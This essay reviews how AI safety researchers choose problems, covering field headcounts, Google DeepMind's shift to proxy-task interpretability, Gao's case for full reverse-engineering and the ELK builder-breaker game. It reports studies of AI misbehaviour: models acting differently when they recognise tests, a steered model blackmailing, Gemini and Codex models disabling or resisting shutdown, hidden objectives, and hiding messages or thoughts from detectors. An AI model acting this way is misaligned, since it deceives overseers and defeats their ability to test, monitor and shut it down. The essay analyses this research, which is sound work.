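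The study left out computer science, so it isn't evidence about AI safety research. It is more useful as an example of how a choice can be good for each person's career while the group covers less ground. The same thing happened to the players who took the ruby, and nobody had to be cynical in either case.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) report that a tool can have the opposite effect. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had followed.

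AlphaFold2 made thousands of neglected proteins easier to study, whereas an early discovery of medium value makes one gene look attractive. Hoelzemann and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they recommend that funders pay for "floodlights", such as mapping the whole human genome. The effect of a new test on alignment research may likewise depend on how many questions it makes easier to study. A benchmark for one behaviour of one model would be more like the discovery about one gene, while a method that let researchers check many kinds of claims about what happens inside models would be more like AlphaFold2.

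### Counting AI safety researchers

Showing the same pattern in AI safety would first require knowing how many people work on each problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The author looked for organisations that focus on or contribute significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence, and estimated how many people each employs for this work. One reader thought that dozens of organisations were missing, and the author had not come across the ones the reader named.

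This total is consistent with almost any view of the streetlight effect, because the number of people working on core problems could have risen, fallen or stayed the same while the field doubled.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field more finely. Its reviewers went through a year of papers and Alignment Forum posts and wrote entries on individual research areas. They call the review shallow because they specialize in almost none of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

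One entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), covers work that applies fairly simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems and uses proxy tasks for feedback. The reviewers estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this work. That would be 5 to 10% of the field's estimated total of 600, but the two estimates come from different people using different definitions.

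The estimate is also uncertain for reasons that affect any such count. One paper in the entry has 35 authors, more than the lower estimate for the whole area, and the people named in it include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and presumably spends much of his time on other work. Many researchers also work in several areas in the same year, so whoever does the count has to decide how to divide them among those areas.

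*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, that 35-author paper, is about whether a model has hidden objectives. This is very close to the question of whether it has goals its developers would reject, which many people consider a core problem. But a critic who saw only the area's description, which emphasizes proxy tasks, might count everyone in the area as an example of the streetlight effect. Sorting researchers by area can therefore misclassify people who work on a core problem.

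The *Evals* page (2025) lists 34 papers on testing AI systems' capabilities, 13 on how well models act on their own over long tasks, 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, 6 on dangerous knowledge about weapons, and 5 on measuring progress toward human-level generality. Capabilities, the largest group, may be the one where success is easiest to define, as the critics would expect.

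However, paper counts overstate the share of researchers doing the work that critics worry about. A researcher who runs a new benchmark every three months adds twelve papers in three years, while someone who spends those years on an ill-posed question may add one, or none if she fails.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also partly assesses importance. For each area, it includes a best guess about which of a list of alignment problems the work would affect if it succeeded. Readers could combine these guesses with the staff estimates to work out how many people are working on each problem. But the list comes from one researcher, known as Davidad, and someone with a different view of the core problems could get a very different answer from the same headcounts. The guesses also assume that the work succeeds, whereas critics of an area often accept that success would be valuable but deny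 that the work is on course to achieve it.

Even perfect counts would not settle the main dispute, because they would not show why an area is crowded. It may be important, results may come easily, companies may be hiring for it, or an early success may have convinced people that it was promising. Figures on trainees' projects at a programme such as MATS would come closer to measuring what newcomers do first, but mentors choose or shape many of these projects. Neither kind of count shows what advice people heard or what they would have done without it.

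Asking experts to rate each area's importance and tractability separately would help with part of this. If even the people working in a crowded area rated it as easy but not very important, that would be good evidence for the critics. Average ratings would be less useful, because experts can disagree too widely. Wentworth would rate most of Leo Gao's list of promising work near zero for importance, so the average of their two ratings would match neither view. A survey would have to report ratings separately for people who disagree about the core problems, and preferably exclude experts' ratings of their own areas.

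### Testing the advice itself

None of these studies tests the advice to choose a well-defined problem. The gem experiment changed what people knew about one option, and the other studies compared researchers who had made their own choices. Two experiments could test the advice more directly, one on whether it changes what newcomers choose and the other on whether a first project affects later work.

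The first experiment would be fairly cheap. The organisers of a training programme would randomly assign newcomers, on arrival, to hear either a talk recommending well-defined problems or an equally long talk on another topic, such as writing papers. Everyone would then propose a project. Researchers who didn't know which talk each person had heard would judge whether the project had an agreed success criterion and how directly it addressed a core problem. If the two groups proposed similar projects, the advice could hardly have caused much of the shift that critics describe. But many newcomers will have heard the advice before they arrive, so a small difference might only mean that the talk told them nothing new.

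The second experiment would take years. Organisers would randomly assign trainees to a scoped or an open-ended first project. Each mentor would supervise trainees from both groups, so that the better mentors didn't all end up in one group. All trainees would get the same length of funding, so that shorter grants couldn't explain why one group left sooner.

After six months, the trainees could all try to reproduce the same unfamiliar result, as a test of basic skill. If the feedback argument is right, those with scoped projects should do better. After three and five years, the organisers would record who was still in the field, what they were working on and who had chosen that work. They would also have to follow up the people who left, since the critics worry particularly about newcomers like Wentworth's Alice.

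The study of neglected genes found the stage at which they dropped out by comparing experimental results with what researchers wrote up. Organisers could also keep trainees' notes, and compare the questions they wrote down in their first month with those in their eventual papers. Wentworth's account of flinching would fit better if the hard questions disappeared within weeks than if they disappeared when a grant came up for renewal.

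The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough people, so an experiment of practical size might easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose that, after three years, 20% of the trainees who began with scoped projects were working on open-ended problems, compared with 30% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 290 people in each group. The total of 580 is nearly as large as the estimate for the whole of technical AI safety in 2025. For a larger difference, such as 20% against 40%, about 80 people in each group would be enough, which several programmes could manage together over a few years.

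The organisers would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. They could count who stays in the field and who works on an open-ended problem, but a person can do either without making AI any safer. To assess the quality of the work, they could use several panels of researchers, each with a different and opposing view of the core problems, and not tell them how each person started. If all the panels preferred the same group's work, that would be informative even to people who think most of the panels are wrong about the core problems. If each panel preferred the group whose work resembled its own, the experiment would still show how first projects affect careers, but not which kind of first project is better.

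## The dispute over measurable tasks in interpretability research

Nobody has run either experiment, but one group of senior researchers has explained in detail why it changed how it chooses problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to explain how whole neural networks work and now preferred projects it could check against a measurable task. Neel Nanda, the mentor whose timetable has newcomers work in sprints of one or two weeks, leads the team. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is the fullest recent defence of measurable problems by people who work on AI safety, and researchers who disagreed replied within days.

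### Why the team gave up on full reverse-engineering

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. The team used to hope to reverse-engineer networks, which means working out from these numbers what procedure a network follows.

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network hard to interpret. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. They hope that each item will match one concept a person can recognise. They can score the result by how few items it uses at a time and by its approximation error, measured by how much worse the first network performs when it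 uses the rewritten activations.

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with less error for the same number of items. It now thinks error was a poor measure of progress. The researchers had wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could make any activation readable, but they learned little about that in the first six months. An error of zero would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and they couldn't say how useful a smaller but nonzero error was.

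The team learned more by trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations directly. One trained to detect dangerous requests to a chatbot might pick up on accidental features of its training examples, such as their length. A classifier built from a few recognisable concepts, such as weapons, ought to avoid this and work better on unfamiliar requests. The team had predicted that sparse autoencoders would have this kind of advantage, but they mostly did not. The tools also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Another group found that sparse autoencoders made better classifiers for personal information, but worse ones when all the data was in English.

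Sparse autoencoders helped researchers notice things they hadn't thought to look for, such as signals inside a model for whether it knows facts about a person or thing. The team still decided to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

This history partly supports both sides of the argument about well-defined problems. Reducing approximation error is a very well-defined problem, and a newcomer following the usual advice could easily have chosen it. The team reports that able people spent months improving the metric without learning much about what they wanted to know. But the team discovered this by using other measurable tasks, and doubts it could have confidently reached the same conclusion without them.

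The team had other reasons to doubt that full reverse-engineering was feasible. Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding concepts in what smaller ones left as error. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first part did. Recent models also reason at length and use software over many steps, which leaves much more to explain. But these models have begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could once only imagine, such as recognising that they are being tested, which gives researchers more to study without fully reverse-engineering a model.

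### A North Star and a proxy task

The team's method starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for artificial general intelligence. This goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can measure progress toward it directly. The researcher picks a proxy task that she can try on a current model. She asks whether success at the task would convince her that she was closer to the North Star, and chooses another task if it wouldn't.

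Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that he wants tasks to be both objective and decent proxies for something that matters. He thinks it is very easy to believe things that are false, and an objective task helps researchers avoid this. The task also has to be a decent proxy because a true finding can still be useless.

The team's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. The larger aim is to find out whether future models are aligned. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them, since testers would otherwise learn little. The proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour.

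Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was such a model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Lindsey's group contrasted a single pair of prompts to build a steering vector, a pattern of activity that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. When they subtracted the vector to make the model less aware of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although in 2024 the Google DeepMind team would have expected them to make such steering easier.

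If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the 8% rate of misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers have to check for it. Researchers also can't treat a higher rate as a better result, because a vector that raised it to 50% might be disrupting the model more. They have to judge separately whether the model has stopped recognising tests, without aiming for a particular rate of misbehaviour.

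Lindsey's group began this project by wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, not by choosing a task first, as the method recommends for a task-driven project. They found that the steered model blackmailed people more often. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The team's best example is therefore good evidence for testing findings on objective tasks, but weaker evidence for starting with the task.

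A second example is closer to the question of whether a model has goals its developers would reject. The North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. For the proxy task, one group trains a model to have a secret goal, and a second group tries to find it. Because the first group knows the goal, everyone can agree on whether the second has found it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an experiment of this kind, in which sparse autoencoders were useful for extracting the goal.

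But the investigators had access to a dataset where a small fraction of documents were obviously suspicious, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated document search. The DeepMind team admires the study but is very unsure whether such a search would work on a real hidden goal. A goal that arose by accident might leave no suspicious documents.

The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve a model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and had been told it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took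 absolute priority, it always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Confusion may explain Gemini's behaviour but not that of other models.

### Projects that begin without a task

A researcher can also start from curiosity and look for a proxy task later. The Google DeepMind team recommends starting with a topic where a discovery would be useful under several views of what matters, such as real examples of models deceiving people. The researcher then sets a time limit and checks every few days whether she is finding anything. The team aims for two weeks but accepts that slow or expensive experiments need longer.

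When the time runs out, the researcher looks for a task that would test her idea. It can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model, and she can design it to fit what she has already found. If she can't find one after a real effort, the team suggests moving on. She may extend the project once, with a new time limit. If several projects end this way, she should consider switching to ones that start from a task.

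Two trainees supervised by the team followed roughly this path. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it was based on, and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences. Many of these sentences began with "Wait" and led the model to reconsider what it had just written. When the trainees supplied that word, the ordinary model continued fairly well. They guessed that it could already reconsider its work but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

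One project in Lindsey's group began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. This led to measurable questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to trick. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start.

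It attributes the group's success to excellent research taste and early access to new models, where the first investigators can find a lot. It doesn't expect many readers to have these advantages, and a newcomer almost certainly doesn't. The team often advises early-stage researchers to set a tentative task, explore it for a few days and then reconsider it. That advice is sensible for most people, but it would be a pity if it kept someone with Lindsey's taste from discovering that ability.

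### Gao's case for understanding

Leo Gao defended the older goal in the same week. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully, although it will be hard and may be impossible. (He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion.)

His first reason is that understanding makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. He compares this to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print out a few values and guess what is happening, but each run gives her only a little information. With a debugger, which lets her inspect the program as it runs, she may discover at once that several of her assumptions were false.

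Gao's second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Knowing why a safety method works gives people a better idea of which changes would make it fail, while a method they only know has worked so far may fail without warning. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

He agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, and thinks full reverse-engineering provides it. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when part of a network becomes active, use it to predict that part's activity, and replace the real values with the predicted ones. If the network performs just as well, the explanation is good. They can also test whether they have found the right circuit, the set of parts that produces a behaviour, by disabling everything else and checking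 whether the behaviour continues.

Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. This creates a bad incentive, because someone who meets a stricter standard may produce a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

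As evidence of progress, he compares recent results with a well-known circuit that researchers found in 2022 for a simple language behaviour. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. It also left out another large part of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and they use a slightly stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient.

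Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trains new models that are easier to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. He guesses the techniques could be extended to existing models. Even if they don't work on the largest ones, he thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would show researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

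One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The commenter argued that it wouldn't help to aim only for being able to answer any particular question given enough time, because being certain of an answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that made it wrong. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the commenter didn't see why he called this ambitious. The commenter still liked most of the research and thought it more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

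Another argument, from a supporter of Gao, is that simple tools may stop working once developers rely on them. If a company trains its model to avoid thoughts that a detector flags, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Researchers who understood the model thoroughly might see why the bad thoughts arose and correct the cause. The supporter thought research aimed at such understanding could succeed in time if people counted work as promising when it might lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

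Gao and the DeepMind team both want measurable progress. Gao would measure how completely and accurately an explanation accounts for what a network does, while the team would measure whether the explanation lets people do something they couldn't do before. The team wants to judge full reverse-engineering the same way. The team's experience with approximation error is a reason to worry about measures like Gao's, although his are more demanding because they test whether an explanation is correct.

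### Breakthroughs that nobody could have planned

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to asking in advance how research will be useful. He is almost certainly Richard Ngo, because others in the discussion call him Richard and mention his arguments with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky held a long published debate about alignment. He thinks important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people who focus on having the most impact, or on work that will be useful within ten years, are less likely to make them. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory.

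This is a better objection to the North Star than to the proxy task. Newton couldn't have listed the uses of his mechanics, but he could check whether it predicted the motions of the planets. The Google DeepMind team would accept a falsifiable prediction of that kind as a proxy task. The team also says that North Stars are probably less relevant to people who simply want to understand networks, though they should still test their ideas. Since Newton and Darwin were exceptionally successful, their examples don't show how often curiosity of this kind succeeds.

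The team had anticipated the objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They expect too many to choose it anyway, because many researchers enjoy it most. One reader of Ngo's comment worried that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now alarms people.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, made a case similar to Ngo's at a workshop that month. Bau (2025) recalls in *In Defense of Curiosity* that Venetian glassmakers around 1600 were doing very useful work on spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used their glass to build a telescope, and the senators of Venice doubled his salary because the telescope let them see distant ships hours earlier. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

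A reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, since he had long wondered whether the Earth moves around the Sun and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and added this to his account. Another reader thought Galileo was curious partly because the telescope gave him a chance of getting a definite answer. With these additions, the story is almost an example of the team's advice on exploration. Galileo used a new instrument to study a question many people already considered important, and what he saw could count for or against an existing theory, though he might have struggled to name a practical North Star.

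Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, discussed Ngo's comment with him at length. Ngo eventually distinguished work meant to make models safer through engineering from work meant to discover something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more of the second kind, partly because people would know in advance whether a solution would work. He thinks the first kind can reduce risk, but only if people get lucky. He also fears that some pragmatic interpretability will merely produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

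Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo was calling engineering, which would include much academic science. He thinks this work could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, though nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Ngo considers full reverse-engineering one of the few parts of AI safety that are robustly good, so he has more to lose than most people if researchers abandon it for proxy tasks.

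### When the proxy drifts from the goal

Another objection is that a proxy task becomes a worse measure as people try harder to succeed at it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only cases where a model explicitly thinks it should lie. The detector could get an excellent score on a test made up of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

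Some made-up numbers show how this could mislead a careful researcher. Suppose a test contains 100 lies, of which 80 involve an explicit admission and 20 don't. Detector A catches every explicit lie and none of the others. Detector B catches 50 of the 80 explicit lies and 15 of the other 20. A future model tells 100 lies, but only 5 involve an admission. If each detector catches the same proportion of each kind as before, the results are:

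| Detector | Lies caught on the current test | Lies caught in the future model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 |
| B | 65 | 74 |

A researcher who goes by the current test will choose A and improve it further, although B would be far more useful later.

The team replies that researchers should regularly look for ways their proxy could differ from what they care about, and try their methods on different data. It also recommends changing or replacing a task that no longer tracks the North Star. The team chose the word "proxy" partly as a reminder that the task isn't the goal.

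In the example, this would work only if someone thought to test the detectors on lies without an admission and could produce some. A would then catch none of them, and the researcher would switch to B. A reviewer of the proposal complained in April 2026 that it doesn't explain how a researcher can tell when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. The complaint is fair, and this is the method's main weakness, because the North Star usually concerns models that don't exist yet.

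A commenter suggested a partial solution, giving current models some of the properties that researchers expect future ones to have. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first few words of its answer for it. This may stop working when models are clever enough to recognise the trick, so the commenter proposed telling a model about the trick, or training it to know about it, and then trying again. This approach can test only for changes that researchers expect. One of the post's authors supported building a model to test one narrow expectation like this, but preferred real models where they offered a good proxy, because they are more realistic.

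In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger named Yogesh argues that the problem begins earlier, with the comparisons that decide which projects continue. Yogesh says interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that ignore them. Projects then continue if they win on the metric, whether or not anyone has understood anything. Yogesh would rather researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

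The DeepMind team would presumably accept part of this, since it tells researchers to use whatever works. But a method for understanding models might take several years to outperform simpler ones, and researchers who drop any method that doesn't yet outperform them would never find out. Gao sympathizes with both concerns. In *leogao's shortform*, he warns that most techniques look good only when compared with a weak baseline, but he also says that people with good research intuitions are most productive when they follow their curiosity without thinking about the resulting paper.

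### What would change their minds

The most obvious disagreement is about how much time remains. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if advanced AI arrives in two to five years. Gao's supporter thought there might well be more than a few years left. Dario Amodei hoped for something closer to Gao's goal on a short schedule. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wanted researchers to develop the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

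But the team says it would favour quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check. Gao also wants steps that people can check, so with longer timelines they would still disagree about what to check.

They also differ about how much good an incomplete understanding can do. By mid-2025, Nanda no longer hoped for a complete one. He told 80,000 Hours (2025) that he had come to favour probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised him as saying that people could muddle through if they picked up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and combined this with other methods.

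How safe that would be depends on which concepts the tools miss. Suppose they can never detect 10% of concepts, and detect each of the others 90% of the times the model uses it. If a dangerous plan relies on a single concept, chosen at random, and the model uses it three times, the chance of detecting it at least once is 0.90 × (1 − 0.10³), or about 90%. Monitoring the model for longer hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from concepts the tools can't detect. And if training has led the model to use those undetectable concepts for dangerous thoughts, the chance of detection could be close to zero.

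The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain a readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore the messy rules, or put limits on how much they matter, and see what it can achieve by studying the readable structure. That is a reasonable bet if dangerous plans have to use the readable structure, but Gao's approach makes more sense if they don't.

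Past research offers some evidence about whether understanding models proves useful later. In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts lists cases where interpretability led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, contributed to better designs for another type of language model. These cases make it harder to dismiss understanding as useless, but they are weaker evidence that it will improve safety, because they improved what models can do and people could measure those improvements immediately.

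Work from 2026 has given each side some support but settled little. *Automated interp Research Agenda*, published by an Oxford group in January 2026, notes that some of what sparse autoencoders find doesn't correspond to concepts people can interpret and act on, which fits the DeepMind team's disappointment. The agenda also warns that a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to its internal processes, and calls for deeper checks of those internals. This is a problem for the DeepMind team, which often begins by reading the reasoning, although in the shutdown case it then tested its explanation by changing the prompt.

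The title of another January 2026 publication, *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, suggests how far full reverse-engineering has to go. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-1 has about 117 million of them. Gao could reply that he plans to train a version of GPT-1 that is easy to interpret, so its size matters less than it would in an ordinary model.

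*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp is right about something important and is missing something. Many people in the dispute also want both kinds of research to continue. One of Gao's readers was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different approaches, as long as both kept publishing. The DeepMind team agrees that full reverse-engineering should be one bet among several, and says it would be delighted by a complex method that demonstrably worked on an important task.

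The team still thinks the next interpretability researcher would usually do more good by working on proxy tasks. This depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team says it is hard to tell whether too many are trying to reverse-engineer networks. Its impression is that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven science. If the team's proposal persuades enough of them to switch, its advice may have to change.

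## How researchers work on problems with no success criterion

A researcher who has no proxy task still needs some way to find out that she is wrong. Researchers can find some errors through argument, without measuring anything. One person proposes a scheme for making AI safe, and another tries to describe a case in which it would fail. If the case holds up, they drop the scheme.

In 2021, Paul Christiano described his research as, roughly, alternating between thinking of a plausible way to train an AI system safely and thinking of a plausible story in which it went badly wrong, meaning that the system strategically deceived people and resisted correction. Christiano, Cotra and Xu then turned this process into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker" in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They applied it to the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, the same problem that defeats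 Alice in Wentworth's story about who leaves the field.

### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that people can't operate it themselves, so an AI system does. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

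A video can look perfect after the diamond is gone, because the system might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owners to install more cameras, but a capable enough system might get around those too. They would also rather not live with powerful systems that keep searching for plans to fool people.

However, if the predictor correctly expects a tampered camera to show a diamond, its calculations must take the tampering into account. The owners could then ask it whether the diamond is still there, if they had a way to get an honest answer.

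In the first round, the builder proposes training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions by using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for cases where they can detect any tampering, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and tampers clumsily. They would train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it is also honest when they can't detect the tampering.

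The breaker replies by describing a world in which to test this. In it, the predictor and the people both work out the probabilities of linked facts, but they use different facts. People think about whether the diamond is in the vault, while the predictor tracks what is at each point in space. The builder hopes training will produce a reporter that translates the predictor's facts into the people's. The breaker points out that training could instead produce a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

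| Case | Is the diamond still there? | Answer from the translator | Answer from the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Later: a theft hidden by undetectable tampering | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so the owners couldn't tell from a perfect score which one they had. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, the imitator even scores better, because it copies the mistakes. The builder can still argue that the breaker's world is impossible, or that training would produce the translator anyway. Without such an argument, the builder loses the round and needs a new scheme.

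The breaker's world can be unlikely. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to reason in much messier ways, but they want a scheme that works in the worst case, even if the predictor happens to be simple. They worry that a method which works on systems about as capable as people could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also think designing for the worst case may be easier, because people can test an idea on a simple imaginary example in minutes.

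To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. A case doesn't count if people would disagree about the right answer.

Breakers also have to withdraw stories that don't make sense. Christiano once imagined a system that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, then noticed that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He replaced that story with one that posed the same threat, in which the simulation was less detailed but still used concepts unfamiliar to people.

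### What the players learn from losing

The builder's next scheme is to have a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer may check three others and see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates viewers will now give wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all hundred. That reporter would answer correctly in training but still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

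So the builder gives people AI assistants to help them learn the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. A network that predicts how proteins fold might need far less computing power than one that could also explain the folding. This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only a little more computing power than the unsafe system. Otherwise, somebody may build the unsafe one.

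Finally, the builder proposes searching for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and having people adopt it. The breaker points out that this picture may not include the concept of a diamond.

The players began by asking how to get honest answers from a model. After four rounds, they are asking the narrower question of how to find the things people care about inside a model whose concepts differ from theirs. In the builder-breaker game, this counts as progress. As a final result, Christiano would accept either a scheme for which nobody can think of a failure or a simple case that seems to defeat every possible scheme. He put the chance of the first at 25 to 50%. In this game, Wentworth's Alice could have written up what she learned as a counterexample.

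The game also works with more than two players. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, offered money for new schemes. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that its researchers could describe a failure for every training strategy they had thought of. According to its *ELK prize results*, the organisation received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

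To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the organisation had already listed. One winner, Sam Marks, imagined a thief who covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The thief raises the screen a little faster at each attempt until, on the tenth, it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. A translator would give almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while an imitator would suddenly switch from "no" to "yes". So training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes what the predictor stores but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the translator's answers would jump too.

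Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task. The judges replied that the reporter might then hide messages to the second system in its wording, or in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how good the proposals were, but most of them explored approaches its researchers had already considered. There may be only a few natural ideas to try, which would encourage anyone hoping to exhaust them. However, the entrants had all read the same report before they started, and it may have influenced which approaches they considered.

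The organisation also admitted that the game involves many fuzzy judgement calls. In every round, someone has to decide whether a failure is plausible. One participant in the wider discussion thought this made the game unfair to builders, arguing that a breaker can dismiss any solution unless the players first agree on what kind of AI system they are defending against.

Christiano accepts that a story about the world can never be as exact as the counterexamples that computer scientists use against ordinary algorithms, but he thinks the difference is mostly one of degree. Early cryptographers also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. This is a good precedent for starting with stories, although researchers who use this method in alignment don't have such definitions yet.

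In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year toward either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Their later work, described in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, starts from the same example of a vault with a tampered camera. The research group EleutherAI also has its own project on the problem, described in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. So the game has at least produced a problem that other people can understand and work on.

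### What a Jupiter-sized computer couldn't do

The builder has to propose a scheme, but some researchers think the field is too confused to produce one worth trying to break. They first look for questions that nobody can yet state properly. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares explained that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found such questions by asking what they would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler".

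They then kept only problems that they could do productive mathematics on straight away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people couldn't safely leave to a machine. The first condition tests tractability, so even this very theoretical programme was partly consistent with the usual advice.

Soares gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, which somebody wants to program to make as much diamond as possible. For many other tasks, that much computing power would be enough. Suppose an indestructible box shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer could treat every program up to a certain length as a theory about the box, discard those that don't fit what it has seen, and give the answers that the remaining programs expect to score best. It wouldn't have to understand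 any of these programs. (If the box could be broken, the plan with the best score would probably be to open it and change the scores.)

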